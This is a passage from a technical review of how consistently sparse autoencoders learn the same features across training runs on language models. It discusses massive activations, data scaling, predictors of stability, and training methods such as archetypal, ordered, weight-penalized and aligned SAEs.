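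The choice of measure does not explain the whole gap. For Pythia-160M, Paulo and Belrose also reported an average cosine of 0.72 for features whose encoder and dictionary matchings agreed and 0.33 for the rest, so the average over all features must have been below 0.72. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the number of features and from whether the autoencoders were trained on layer outputs or the residual stream. Length of training can't explain it, because Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens and found that longer training raises the overlap.

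Selection probably contributed too, because Song and colleagues kept the settings with the highest agreement, whereas Paulo and Belrose did not tune for overlap. Paulo and Belrose did find that overlap fell as the number of active features per input, $k$, rose, so a search over settings can find noticeably higher agreement than a default would give. The score of 0.80 is attainable on a small model, while 30% is closer to what someone might get from a large SAE trained without regard to seeds.

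### Features that return in nearly every run

With two or three runs, one can't tell a feature that returns half the time from one that returns almost always. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7 to it. If $X_i$ is that count for feature $i$, the estimated *reappearance probability* is

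$$\hat p_i = \frac{X_i}{95}.$$

The average was about 0.75. About 52% of features returned in at least 95% of runs and are called stable. Another 10% returned in at most 5% of runs and are called unstable. The remaining 38% were in between and have neither label.

Many of the unstable features fired on spelling, such as the letters "Tor" at the start of a word, whereas typical stable features fired on phrases like "so as to" or on reflexive pronouns. Among features with accurate descriptions, 39% of the unstable ones and 11% of the stable ones had the word "substring" in their descriptions. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone with 88% accuracy on a balanced test of 100 features.

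Gerasimov and colleagues then tested how much each group matters by *masking*, which means setting the activations of chosen features to zero before the decoder rebuilds the input. Stable features fire on 0.44% of tokens and unstable ones on 0.18%, and more of the stable features fire strongly. To make the comparison fair, they masked $N$ random stable features against $4N$ random unstable ones, and repeated each draw ten times. They measured how accurately the decoder rebuilt the input, and how well GPT-2 predicted the next token with the reconstruction inserted. Masking even a large number of unstable features made only a modest difference on both measures, while masking far fewer stable features did much more damage.

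This result supports the view that the features carrying most of the information recur across seeds and that the ones that change are mostly minor. A control experiment strengthens this view. The stable group collapsed when SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, so stability reflects something that GPT-2 learned. Automatic descriptions could still score highly on the random model, so a feature can be easy to describe without reflecting anything the model learned. This weakens the case for unshared features that relies on their readable descriptions.

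The share of features that count as stable depends on the type of SAE, but the results conflict on which type is more stable. Gerasimov and colleagues found that only 0.3% of features were unstable in a ReLU SAE with about 62 active features per input, compared with 9.8% in the TopK SAE. The ReLU SAE explained less of the variance, 83.3% against 89.2%. Paulo and Belrose also found that ReLU SAEs overlapped more on GPT-2. But in Song and colleagues' comparison on Pythia-160M, TopK SAEs had the highest agreement. Their ReLU SAEs had a lower average because many features rarely fired and rarely matched. Without a comparison under the same settings, we can't conclude that TopK is generally more or less consistent.

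### When the most important features fail to return

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, reported an apparently opposite result. They ranked each feature of GPT-2 SAEs by how much the model's next-token loss rose when they set that feature alone to zero. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. In seven of the ten language models tested, the top 50 features recurred less often than features in the dictionary as a whole.

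They attribute this to *massive activations*, a peculiarity of language models in which a few coordinates take on enormous values at a few tokens, often the first in a text. The model uses these values to direct its attention. As a result, most of the variation in the activations lies along one direction, the first principal component, which accounted for 97% of the variance in GPT-2 and 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

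A TopK SAE can represent this direction in many equally good ways. Let $v$ be the direction and $u$ any other direction at right angles to it. One run could learn a feature that points along $v$. Another could learn the pair

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u,$$

and rebuild a signal of strength $a$ as

$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-).$$

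The parts along $u$ cancel. A third run could do the same with a different $u$. At $\theta = 80°$, its features would have a cosine of only 0.03 with the second run's. Delisle and Tan call such features tiles.

The same construction shows why a tile looks so important. If someone removes $d_-$ and keeps $d_+$, half of the signal along $v$ is lost and the part along $u$ no longer cancels. The squared error is

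$$\frac{a^2}{4\cos^2\theta},$$

which is $8.3\,a^2$ at $80°$. Removing *both* features costs only $a^2$. The large effect of removing one tile therefore comes mostly from an error that the removal itself introduces.

Measurements support this explanation. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top feature outside the dominant direction, which leaves the reconstruction of that direction intact. This produced about 97% of the full effect. Tiles made up about 1% of the features in use in each model, and at most 2.6% of tiles recurred. A penalty on activation size should discourage tiles, because at $80°$ the pair needs a total activation of $5.8\,a$ where a single aligned feature needs $a$. With a small penalty, the share of GPT-2's top 50 features that recurred rose from 6% to 95%, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed.

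Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the SAE's output raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred in GPT-2 from 5.5% to 73%. The share across the whole dictionary barely changed, from 47% to 44%. Massive activations thus explain why the top of the ranking was so unstable, but not most of the ordinary disagreement between runs.

The tiles were also of little use for changing a model's behavior. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top 50 features. To succeed, an edit also had to leave the preference unchanged when only a noun other than the subject had changed. With the original rankings, the edits never succeeded on GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. When they excluded features that leaned towards the dominant direction, the edits succeeded in 9% of cases on GPT-2 and 32% on Pythia-1.4B.

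### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments set features to zero in TopK SAEs trained on the middle layers of GPT-2, but the two teams chose the features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues grouped features by stability and masked random samples from each group, so their result describes a typical unstable feature. Delisle and Tan ranked features by importance and looked only at the top 50 of about 3,000, so their result describes extreme cases. Most unstable features can be unimportant even if most of the very important ones are unstable.

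Outside the extreme cases, the two papers' results agree. In GPT-2, 46% of the top 150 features in Delisle and Tan's ranking recurred, about the same share as in the whole dictionary, and 60% of the top 300 did. In the two Gemma models, where one direction dominates less, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred. Across all features, Delisle and Tan found a weak positive correlation between importance and recurrence in every model.

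The effect on loss also depends on whether features are removed one at a time or together. Removing GPT-2's top 50 features one at a time raised the loss by 4.8 nats in total (a nat is the unit of next-token loss). Removing a group of 455 features that lean towards the dominant direction together raised it by only 2.4 nats. Each single removal breaks the cancellation between tiles, whereas joint removal eliminates many of the conflicting parts along with the signal.

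Setting a feature to zero is a questionable test. Delisle and Tan repeated the ranking with a gentler change, replacing each positive activation with another positive value that the same feature takes elsewhere. With this change, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. The choice of replacement therefore accounts for much of the effect in some models but not in all.

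These differences may not be the whole explanation. A random draw of several hundred unstable features would probably include a few tiles, and masking those should have done visible damage, but it didn't. Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained over 99% of the variance, because reconstructing the one dominant direction is enough to explain nearly all of it. Gerasimov and colleagues' SAEs explained 89%, so that direction probably had much less weight in their experiment, perhaps because of how they normalized the activations or chose the tokens. That would explain the lack of visible damage. Running both tests on the same SAEs would settle this.

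A feature's rank when features are removed one at a time is therefore poor evidence that it is one of the model's own units. Comparing runs exposed the mistake here, since a researcher with only one SAE would have seen 50 features with large effects and no sign that most were artefacts. Explained variance can also mislead. The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

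### Good reconstruction comes before stable features

Reconstruction and recurrence also respond differently to the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained four types of SAE on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and compared each SAE with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference with 5 million tokens and very close with 25 million. But for a BatchTopK SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference at 5 million tokens, and 29% at 50 million.

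Other common tests were no better at detecting the difference. Automatic descriptions did not become steadily more accurate with more data, and in several settings the SAEs trained on less data scored higher. A test of whether a single feature can identify a given concept gave similar results at every dataset size. An SAE can therefore pass the standard evaluations long before its features have settled.

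Rare features are a plausible reason. A concept that appears once in a million tokens occurs about five times in the smallest training set and 500 times in the reference. Missing it barely changes the average error but leaves one more feature unmatched. The counts also reflect both the smaller amount of data and any difference that would remain between two full-length runs, so they can't be compared directly with agreement between seeds.

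Ghosh and colleagues prove that, as the amount of data grows without limit, an SAE trained on a fixed fraction of the data learns the same features as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution. If runs still disagree after a great deal of training, at least one of these assumptions probably fails. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features fell with more data but levelled off at about 8%. The plateau alone isn't enough to determine which assumption is at fault.

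### Predicting recurrence from a single run

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so it would be useful to identify stable features from a single run. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* tests six statistics that require only one trained SAE: how often a feature fires, how strongly it fires, how much worse the reconstruction is without it, the length of its encoder vector, its encoder bias, and its *neighbor crowding*. Crowding is the average cosine between a feature's dictionary vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary.

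The researchers trained three TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither, and left out the features in between. They fitted a simple classifier to the six statistics. Its AUROC was 0.869, meaning a randomly chosen stable feature scored higher than a randomly chosen unstable one 87% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5, and firing frequency alone gave 0.610. Leaving out the in-between features makes the task easier than it would be in practice.

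Crowding was the best single predictor of stability, at 0.816, and features in crowded regions were more stable. The researchers had expected the reverse, because they thought every run would have to find an isolated direction, while different runs could settle on different directions in a crowded region. A feature in a crowded region might pass the cosine test by matching an unrelated neighbour, so they also compared when the matched features fire. The typical correlation was 0.90 for matched features and close to zero for the second-best match, so the matches appear to be real. The researchers suggest that crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents with several features, but they haven't tested this.

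A classifier trained on Pythia-70M to predict which features will recur scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, almost as high as one trained on that model's own features (0.852). On GPT-2 it scored 0.772 after the researchers rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range, but did worse than guessing without rescaling. Researchers could therefore do multiple runs once, on a small model, and use the resulting classifier to screen features in other models. Because the classifier only predicts recurrence, this screening has all the limits of recurrence as evidence, including the possibility that the same error appears in every run.

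In the same experiments, stability depended strongly on the sparsity setting. After a billion tokens, 64% of all features were stable at $k = 64$ and 56% at $k = 128$, but only 3% at $k = 256$. Most features at $k = 256$ had almost stopped firing, and even among the active ones only about 16% were stable.

### What a filter for stable features would discard

Keeping only the features that recur across runs would remove many that respond to fragments of spelling, and would worsen the reconstruction of GPT-2's activations only slightly. It would also remove a disproportionate number of rare features, a risk that Song and colleagues themselves warn about.

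The masking experiments are weak evidence that rare features don't matter, because they average over ordinary text. Suppose a feature fires on one token in a million and improves the model's prediction there by one nat, a large effect. Removing it raises the average loss by only 0.000001 nats. By comparison, the 50 most important features in GPT-2 had an average effect of 0.013 nats, even after Delisle and Tan had excluded the tiles. A feature for a rare but dangerous behaviour could therefore have a negligible average effect and still be what an auditor is looking for.

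Some of the studies also leave out rare features. Delisle and Tan count only features that fire on at least about one token in a thousand. This keeps nearly the whole dictionary in GPT-2, but only 5,098 of 14,336 features in Qwen-2.5-7B. *Neighbor Crowding* requires at least 100 activations in 1.31 million tokens, which would exclude most of the features in the first two rows of Song and colleagues' table. Such limits are practical, since nobody can estimate a feature's effect from three activations. But the finding that unstable features matter less has hardly been tested on rare features, where a mistake could be most serious.

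How rare a concept is also depends on the training text. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five different collections of text and found that between 26% and 59% of features had a match in an SAE trained on another collection. Features that were common in both collections were more likely to match. A concept that is too rare to produce a stable feature in general web text may be common in medical records or in transcripts of attempted fraud. An auditor looking for a particular concept could train several SAEs on text where it is common and check whether the feature recurs, instead of discarding the feature because it didn't recur in SAEs trained on text where the concept is rare.

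## Training runs to agree by adding a preference

Filtering features by recurrence leaves the SAEs unchanged. Other researchers change the training so that separate runs end with more similar dictionaries. They add a loss term or a weight constraint that favours some dictionaries over others. Critics object that runs may then agree only because of this addition, and that the dictionary they agree on may be no better than the ones it replaced.

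### The arbitrariness objection

Suppose ten runs produce ten different dictionaries that are equally sparse and reconstruct a model's activations equally well. The loss doesn't favor any of them. If a researcher adds a rule that only one of the ten satisfies, every run will learn that one and agreement will rise to 1. But a different rule would have produced the same agreement on another of the ten. On the circle, for example, requiring one feature to point straight up gives every run the same rotation, but we learn nothing about the circle from this.

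This objection does not apply to a rule if there is a reason to think it is true of the model, apart from the agreement it produces. Researchers also have to check why agreement rose, since a method can raise the agreement score just by using fewer features.

In the extreme case, a researcher draws one random dictionary, freezes it and uses it in every run, so each run trains only its encoder. Dictionary agreement is then exactly 1, but the dictionary contains nothing learned from the model. Such an SAE would probably fail the usual tests.

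Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs much like this on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 features and 500 million tokens. In one version, the dictionary stayed fixed at its random starting values. In another, the encoder's directions stayed fixed at theirs, so chance largely decided which inputs activate each feature. In a third, the dictionary vectors could move, but each had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. They calculated that such a dictionary has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of being able to reach any particular direction.

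The best of these random versions scored close to fully trained SAEs on three common tests. The first measures how well a language model can use a feature's description to predict which texts activate the feature. The random version scored 0.87 and the trained SAE scored 0.90. The second, probing, measures how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment (0.69 for the random version, 0.72 for the trained SAE). The third, editing, measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a city, such as its country, without altering others (0.73 for the random version, 0.72 for the trained SAE).

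However, the best version was not the same one on every test. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with about 160 active features per input:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random dictionary | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

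The entirely random dictionary described above is clearly worse at reconstruction and editing. Anyone who checked explained variance would notice the problem, but someone who reported only agreement, interpretability and probing might miss it. The dictionary was also not fully independent of the data, because Korznikov and colleagues matched the spread of its vectors to that of Gemma's activations.

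The dictionary that stays near its random start is harder to detect. If every run used the same start, two runs' versions of a feature would each be within 37° of the same starting direction. Their cosine would therefore be at least 0.28, and about 0.64 if they had moved in unrelated directions. If each run had its own random start, agreement would probably be far lower even though each SAE would be just as good at editing, because almost all of the agreement came from the shared start.

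Korznikov and colleagues built the random versions to show that common tests can't certify an SAE's features. They did not measure agreement between runs, and they do not draw any inference about enforcing it. Their result supports only the limited inference that common scores might not reveal an arbitrary choice of dictionary. Whether a particular method's choice is arbitrary depends on what the method favours.

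### Features tied to the data

One published method came close to the fixed dictionary by accident. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) required each dictionary vector to be a weighted average of real activations, apart from a small correction. This was partly to improve agreement and partly because a vector that points away from all the data may not correspond to anything the model does. On the vision model DINOv2, these SAEs reached an agreement of 0.927, compared with 0.542 for ordinary TopK SAEs with almost the same explained variance. But the averages were over a fixed set of cluster centres, and every run started with those centres as its dictionary, so the runs agreed perfectly before training began.

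In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) tested the effects of the constraint and the shared start separately. On Pythia-160M, ordinary TopK SAEs that started from the same cluster centres ended closer together than the archetypal ones, with an average cosine distance of 0.112 against 0.170. With different random starts, the archetypal runs converged more slowly than ordinary runs. After 50 million tokens, a feature's average distance to its nearest counterpart was about 0.35, against 0.17 for ordinary TopK. They therefore recommend starting runs far apart and tracking whether they converge, because runs can score high at the end just because they started close together.

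Similarity from a shared initialization can easily persist through training. In one of Korznikov and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most dictionary vectors still pointed in almost exactly their initial directions.

### Rewarding agreement directly

The most direct way to make runs agree is to put agreement into the loss. Marks, Paren and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with a method they called Mutual Feature Regularization. This is the side-by-side method that Song and colleagues criticized. It trains $N$ SAEs together and adds the penalty

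$$\frac{\alpha}{\binom{N}{2}} \sum_{i<j} \bigl(1 - \text{MMCS}(W^{(i)}, W^{(j)})\bigr).$$

Here $W^{(i)}$ contains the feature vectors of the $i$-th SAE, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. For each feature in one SAE, MMCS takes the cosine with the most similar feature in the other, and averages these cosines. The penalty is zero whenever all the SAEs have the same dictionary, whichever dictionary that is. Which dictionary they share therefore depends on the reconstruction error and, if several dictionaries reconstruct equally well, on chance.

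Marks and colleagues rewarded agreement because they expected that a feature learned by several SAEs would be more likely to be real. They tested this on synthetic data with 512 true features in 256 dimensions. They trained two ordinary SAEs separately and compared each feature with its counterpart in the other SAE and with the closest true feature. The two similarities had a correlation of 0.625, so features that matched better across the SAEs tended to be closer to a true feature.

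Each SAE also had a group of exceptions, features that closely matched features of the other SAE but resembled no true feature. There were about 15 in some runs and about five in others, and they fired much less often than other features. A penalty that rewards agreement rewards these false features as much as true ones. Marks and colleagues dealt with them separately, by restarting an SAE with new random weights if too many of its features were inactive early in training. With the restarts in place, adding the penalty changed the final reconstruction loss by only 2.4%, so most of the improvement in that loss seems to have come from the restarts.

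The correlation of 0.625 also came from SAEs that had trained independently, so it may not hold once the loss rewards agreement. Agreement between independent runs is good evidence, but it is much weaker evidence if the runs were trained to agree.

On GPT-2 Small, Marks and colleagues trained five SAEs together, each with a different number of active features. They report that the method lowered reconstruction loss by up to 21%, but they calculated this by dividing the difference by the new loss. As a share of the ordinary SAE's loss, the largest reduction was 17.5%, for the SAE with six active features. With 30 active features, the loss rose by 8.6%. When the researchers inserted the reconstructions into GPT-2, its predictions were somewhat better with all five SAEs than with the ordinary ones. But every SAE was poor after only 2 million tokens of training. GPT-2's prediction loss was about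 10 with the reconstructions and 3.12 without them.

These experiments don't show whether the penalty leads to a dictionary determined by the data. One could test this by training two separate groups of SAEs, applying the penalty within each group, and measuring agreement *between* the groups. If agreement is higher than it is between ordinary SAEs, the penalty helps runs find something determined by the data. If the SAEs agree within each group but the two groups learn different dictionaries, the penalty has only made the SAEs in each group share an arbitrary choice.

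Gerasimov and colleagues used recurrence without training runs to agree. They trained SAEs independently, collected the unique features found across seeds, and used this pool to construct new SAEs that were more stable and explained as much of the variance. Recurrence in the original runs is still independent evidence, but agreement between two SAEs built from the same pool is not, because they share a source.

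### Ranking the features

Wang and colleagues' ordered SAE, which recovered features well in their main synthetic experiment, doesn't reward agreement. It ranks the features instead. Leaving out the bias, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p(\ell)\,\Bigl\lVert x - \sum_{i=1}^{\ell} f_i(x)\,a_i \Bigr\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to a reconstruction that uses only the first $\ell$ features. The technique is called nested dropout, because training drops all features after the $\ell$-th. The first feature takes part in every reconstruction and the last in only one, so training pushes the most useful features to the front. A Matryoshka SAE applies the same idea to a few large groups, within which the order doesn't matter.

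Numbering the features differently can't raise dictionary agreement, because the matching between runs ignores order. Any gain must come from a change in *which* features the SAE learns. Wang and colleagues state a theorem that if the data come from a true dictionary that meets the spark condition, every minimum of the loss is that dictionary, with its features in order of frequency.

A small example contradicts the theorem. Let the true features be $t_1 = (1, 0)$ and $t_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and let each be active alone, at strength 1, on half of the inputs. The SAE has two features, of which one may be active at a time, and $p(1) = p(2) = \tfrac12$. The true dictionary reconstructs every input perfectly when both features are available. When only the first is available, it misses half of the inputs completely. Its average loss is

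$$\tfrac12 \cdot 0 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 0.25 .$$

A first feature that points halfway between $t_1$ and $t_2$ reconstructs every input with a squared error of 0.2, with or without the second feature, so the loss is only 0.2. Every run that reaches the minimum learns this blend as its first feature, so the runs agree on something that is not a true feature. The true dictionary has the lower loss only if $p(1)$ is below 0.4, so the researcher's choice of weights can decide what all the runs agree on.

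Wang and colleagues also tested ordered SAEs on Gemma-2 2B, with 4,096 features and nine seeds. The order of the features was fairly reproducible, with a rank correlation of almost 0.8 between runs. The early features agreed better across runs than those of a Matryoshka SAE with randomly chosen group sizes. This advantage disappeared between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features, and over the whole dictionary the ordered SAE agreed less well than the Matryoshka SAEs. On Pythia-70M, the advantage ended after about 128 features. The ordered SAEs on Gemma also reconstructed slightly worse, so Wang and colleagues compared versions with similar reconstruction loss.

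The late features may hardly have trained. When Wang and colleagues started two ordered SAEs on Pythia-70M from the same seed but trained them on different datasets, agreement over the whole dictionary was 0.8. They suspect it was this high because the later features change so little during training. With different seeds, barely trained late features would instead lower the average agreement.

An ordered SAE may therefore behave partly like a smaller one. One useful control would be an ordinary SAE with about 1,000 features. Another would be to compare only an ordinary SAE's most frequently firing features between runs, since common features recur more often anyway. Without these controls, it's unclear whether ranking makes features more stable or just moves the stable ones to the front.

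Putting the most useful features first makes practical sense for reconstruction, but nobody has shown that a language model's concepts are ordered this way. Wang and colleagues come close to the critics' own description when they write that their loss "effectively selects a canonical basis" and warn that a wrong order can "suppress equally valid alternative bases".

### Penalizing large weights

Penalizing large weights is a standard way to steer training towards simpler solutions. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* added the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights, times a small constant $\lambda_w$, to the loss of TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M. The dictionary vectors had a fixed length of one, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder.

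The share of features that passed the strict matching rule rose from under 2% to about 35%. But these percentages include only features still in use, and the penalty had left most of the dictionary unused. In the SAEs with 40 active features per input, 1,699 of 16,384 features were still in use.

The number of shared features rose much less than the percentage did, from about 328 (2% of 16,384) to about 595 (35% of 1,699). If the original 328 had survived unchanged while most of the others died, the percentage would still have risen to 19%. The loss of features could therefore explain much of the increase, but probably not all of it.

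The unpenalized SAEs were also unusually unstable. Fewer than 10% of their features recurred under the looser matching rule, and the penalty raised this to about 50%. In the *Neighbor Crowding* experiments on the same model, up to 64% of features recurred in both other runs with no penalty. The settings differ, but longer training or a better choice of size might have increased recurrence as much as the penalty did.

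The researchers suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn much the same dictionary, but they leave that comparison, the most informative control here, to future work. If the smaller SAE agreed equally well across runs, the penalty would be a convenient way to choose a dictionary's size, whereas weaker agreement would mean the penalty also influences which features survive.

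A smaller experiment suggests that weight penalties can make runs agree more without shrinking the dictionary much. On images of handwritten digits, a penalty on the absolute values of the weights raised strict sharing from 1.7% to 14.1% while nearly all features stayed in use. But those SAEs worked directly on pixels, so the result may not apply to a language model's activations.

The penalty also seemed to make features more useful for steering. The researchers added a feature's vector to the model's activations while it wrote text, and a language model judged whether the text had moved towards the feature's described meaning. The success rate was 6.3% for ordinary SAEs and 13.0% for penalized ones. But the 13.0% excludes 115 of the 300 features sampled from the penalized SAE, which the researchers did not steer with because they had no valid description. All 300 features from the ordinary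 SAE had one. Counting the 115 as failures lowers the penalized SAE's rate to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could plausibly be due to chance.

The general argument for small weights is that a feature should earn its place. Suppose that a feature fires on a fraction $p$ of inputs and lowers the squared error by $g$ each time, and that its encoder vector is $w$. It is worth keeping only if

$$p\,g > \lambda_w \lVert w \rVert^2 .$$

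The right side doesn't depend on how often the feature fires, so of two equally helpful features, the rarer one dies first. This makes sense for compressing data, but it is a poor reason to think that the surviving features are the ones the model itself uses.

### Linking the encoder to the decoder

Agreement can also rise without any loss of features. In an ordinary SAE, a feature's encoder vector and dictionary vector can point in unrelated directions. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, instead required that

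$$e_i \cdot a_i = 1$$

for every feature, where $e_i$ is the feature's row of the encoder and $a_i$ its dictionary vector. If an activation consists of $a_i$ alone at strength 3, the encoder then reads off 3 for that feature, before any bias. Of the two conditions for an encoder to undo its decoder exactly, this is the one that a large dictionary can still meet.

This preference has better support than the others because it follows from what an encoder is for. In ordinary SAEs, the product $e_i \cdot a_i$ tends to be either high or close to zero. Features with a higher product were more likely to recur in another SAE (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (0.32). The constraint doesn't determine the dictionary by itself, since an encoder can satisfy it for any set of dictionary vectors, but it changes the path that training takes.

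SAEs trained with the constraint on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B generally reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity. The constraint also nearly eliminated features that never fire, which made up about 20% of ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. TopK SAEs with about 65,000 features agreed more with each other throughout training. A shrinking dictionary can't explain the higher agreement, because the SAEs used more of their features.

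However, reviving dead features can itself raise the score. Suppose that 20% of an SAE's features are dead and match at a cosine of 0.1, while the rest match at 0.8. The average is 0.66. If the dead features become active and match as well as the others, the average rises to 0.80, although the features that already worked are no more stable than before. Comparing only live features would separate the two effects. Most of these SAEs were also trained on only 50 million tokens, so the constraint may make runs agree sooner without increasing their final agreement. Training SAEs with and without the constraint until agreement stops rising would test this.

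### Preferences that every SAE already has

Defenders of these methods can answer that every SAE has preferences built in. Sparsity is one, and the choice of 4,096 features over 65,000 is another. An L1 penalty and a limit on the number of active features both enforce sparsity, but they can favour different dictionaries for the same data. Someone who accepts these choices can't reject an ordering or a weight penalty merely because a researcher added it.

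Preferences may even be necessary. Fel and colleagues cite theorems from research on other autoencoders, under which a method is guaranteed to recover the underlying concepts only if its built-in assumptions match how the data arose. They tested their own assumption by running collages of known objects through vision models. On DINOv2, the best archetypal feature for an object indicated its presence with about 95% accuracy, against 81% for a TopK SAE. Such evidence can address the arbitrariness objection because it doesn't depend on agreement between runs. However, part of the advantage could come from the cluster centres, since the test didn't include an ordinary SAE with the same start.

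Brzozowski and Chung compare their constraint to convolutional networks, which process every part of an image with the same weights. An unrestricted network could learn to do this by itself, but building it in makes learning easier. The comparison is apt, but it also shows that a good preference needs to rest on prior knowledge. People knew that objects can appear anywhere in a picture before they trained any network, and this justifies convolution. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model organizes its concepts. Sparsity is also an assumption, even though everyone uses it and it has some support from small networks.

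A rule for choosing dictionaries can be useful even if it is only a convention. The metre is no truer than the foot, but engineers who share a unit can compare their measurements. Similarly, a shared rule could let researchers keep their feature descriptions when they retrain on new data, which a single published SAE doesn't allow. Researchers can test how well this works. Wang and colleagues found that agreement between ordered SAEs fell by 0.1 to 0.2 when the two runs used different collections of text.

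Dictionaries differ from units of length because they can't always be converted exactly. Feet convert to metres exactly, and every true statement about a length stays true. Two dictionaries convert exactly only if they describe the same part of the activations, as the two pairs of vectors that span one plane do. Even then, the conversion can change how many features an activation uses. Real SAEs also miss part of every activation, and if two of them miss different parts, no exact conversion exists.

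A convention for choosing among dictionaries also can't support a claim that depends on which dictionary it chooses. Suppose a weight penalty cuts a dictionary from 16,384 features to 1,699, and an auditor finds no feature for deception among those left. A hundred more runs with the same penalty would add very little evidence, because the penalty might discard a deception feature in every run.

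## Improving agreement by solving the sparse coding problem more accurately

Adding a preference to training makes sense if several dictionaries achieve the same loss. But runs might also differ because an SAE's encoder computes poor codes and training then fits the dictionary to them. If so, better codes would bring runs closer together without such a preference.

### How poor codes can mislead the dictionary

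*Sparse coding* means finding the best code for an activation $x$ when the dictionary $A$ is fixed. With at most $k$ active features, and leaving out the bias, the problem is

$$\min_{z}\; \lVert x - A z \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{where } z \text{ has at most } k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

Computing exact solutions is infeasible for large dictionaries, and even approximate methods have to run a new search for every input. An SAE instead trains one encoder for all inputs, which produces each code in a single pass. This is called *amortized* inference, and *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes an SAE as an amortized approximation to sparse coding. The *amortization gap* is how much worse the encoder's codes are than the best codes for the same dictionary.

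O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that an encoder made of a linear map and a simple nonlinearity must leave such a gap, even when the true codes are recoverable in principle. The earlier rank argument suggests that this happens because a large dictionary has too many features for each encoder row to respond only to its own.

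A wrong code also affects the dictionary. For one input, gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$ changes each dictionary vector by

$$a_i \;\leftarrow\; a_i + 2\eta\, f_i(x)\,(x - \hat{x}).$$

Suppose the dictionary is correct, with $a_1 = t_1$ and $a_2 = t_2$, and the input is $t_1 + t_2$. With the right code, $(1, 1)$, the error is zero and the dictionary doesn't change. But if the encoder misses the second feature and returns $(1, 0)$, the error is $t_2$, and the update moves $a_1$ away from its correct value and towards $t_2$. Encoders that start from different seeds may make different mistakes and push their dictionaries in different directions. Choi and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis about why runs disagree.

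Better codes can't remove every disagreement. On the circle, all rotations of the dictionary have the same loss even with the best possible codes.

### Three changes to the TopK SAE

Nelson and colleagues designed the iSAE (identifiable SAE) by changing a TopK SAE in up to three ways. One change is to allow negative activations. An ordinary TopK SAE needs two opposite features to represent a direction along which activations vary both ways. AbsTopK, a rule other researchers proposed in 2025, keeps the $k$ encoder outputs with the largest absolute values, along with their signs, so a single feature is enough.

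Another change is a penalty based on the restricted isometry property, which rules out very different codes for nearly the same activation. Nelson and colleagues write the penalty in terms of eigenvalues, but for dictionary vectors of length one it equals

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S}\; \sum_{\substack{j \in S \\ j \neq i}} \langle a_i, a_j \rangle^2 .$$

The set $S$ contains the $2k$ features with the largest encoder outputs for an input, the $k$ active ones and the $k$ that came closest to being active. These are the features an encoder could most easily confuse. $R$ would be zero if they were all at right angles to each other, and it is about 0.10 for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions.

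The last change replaces the one-pass encoder with one that revises its code several times:

$$z^{(t)} = \text{AbsTopK}\bigl(M z^{(t-1)} + W_{\text{enc}}(x - b)\bigr), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0 .$$

The learned matrix $M$ corrects each feature's activation using the activations of the others. Suppose two features have a cosine of 0.6, the encoder rows equal the dictionary vectors, and the input is the first feature alone. A single pass gives the code $(1, 0.6)$, which wrongly includes the second feature. If $M$ subtracts 0.6 times each feature's activation from the other's input, the second feature's activation is down to 0.08 at the fifth step, and the first's is 1. With only two features, different encoder weights could have avoided the error in one pass, but no encoder weights can do this for a dictionary much larger than the number of dimensions. Nelson and colleagues used five steps, which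 raised the training time from about four hours to five.

### Lower error without higher agreement

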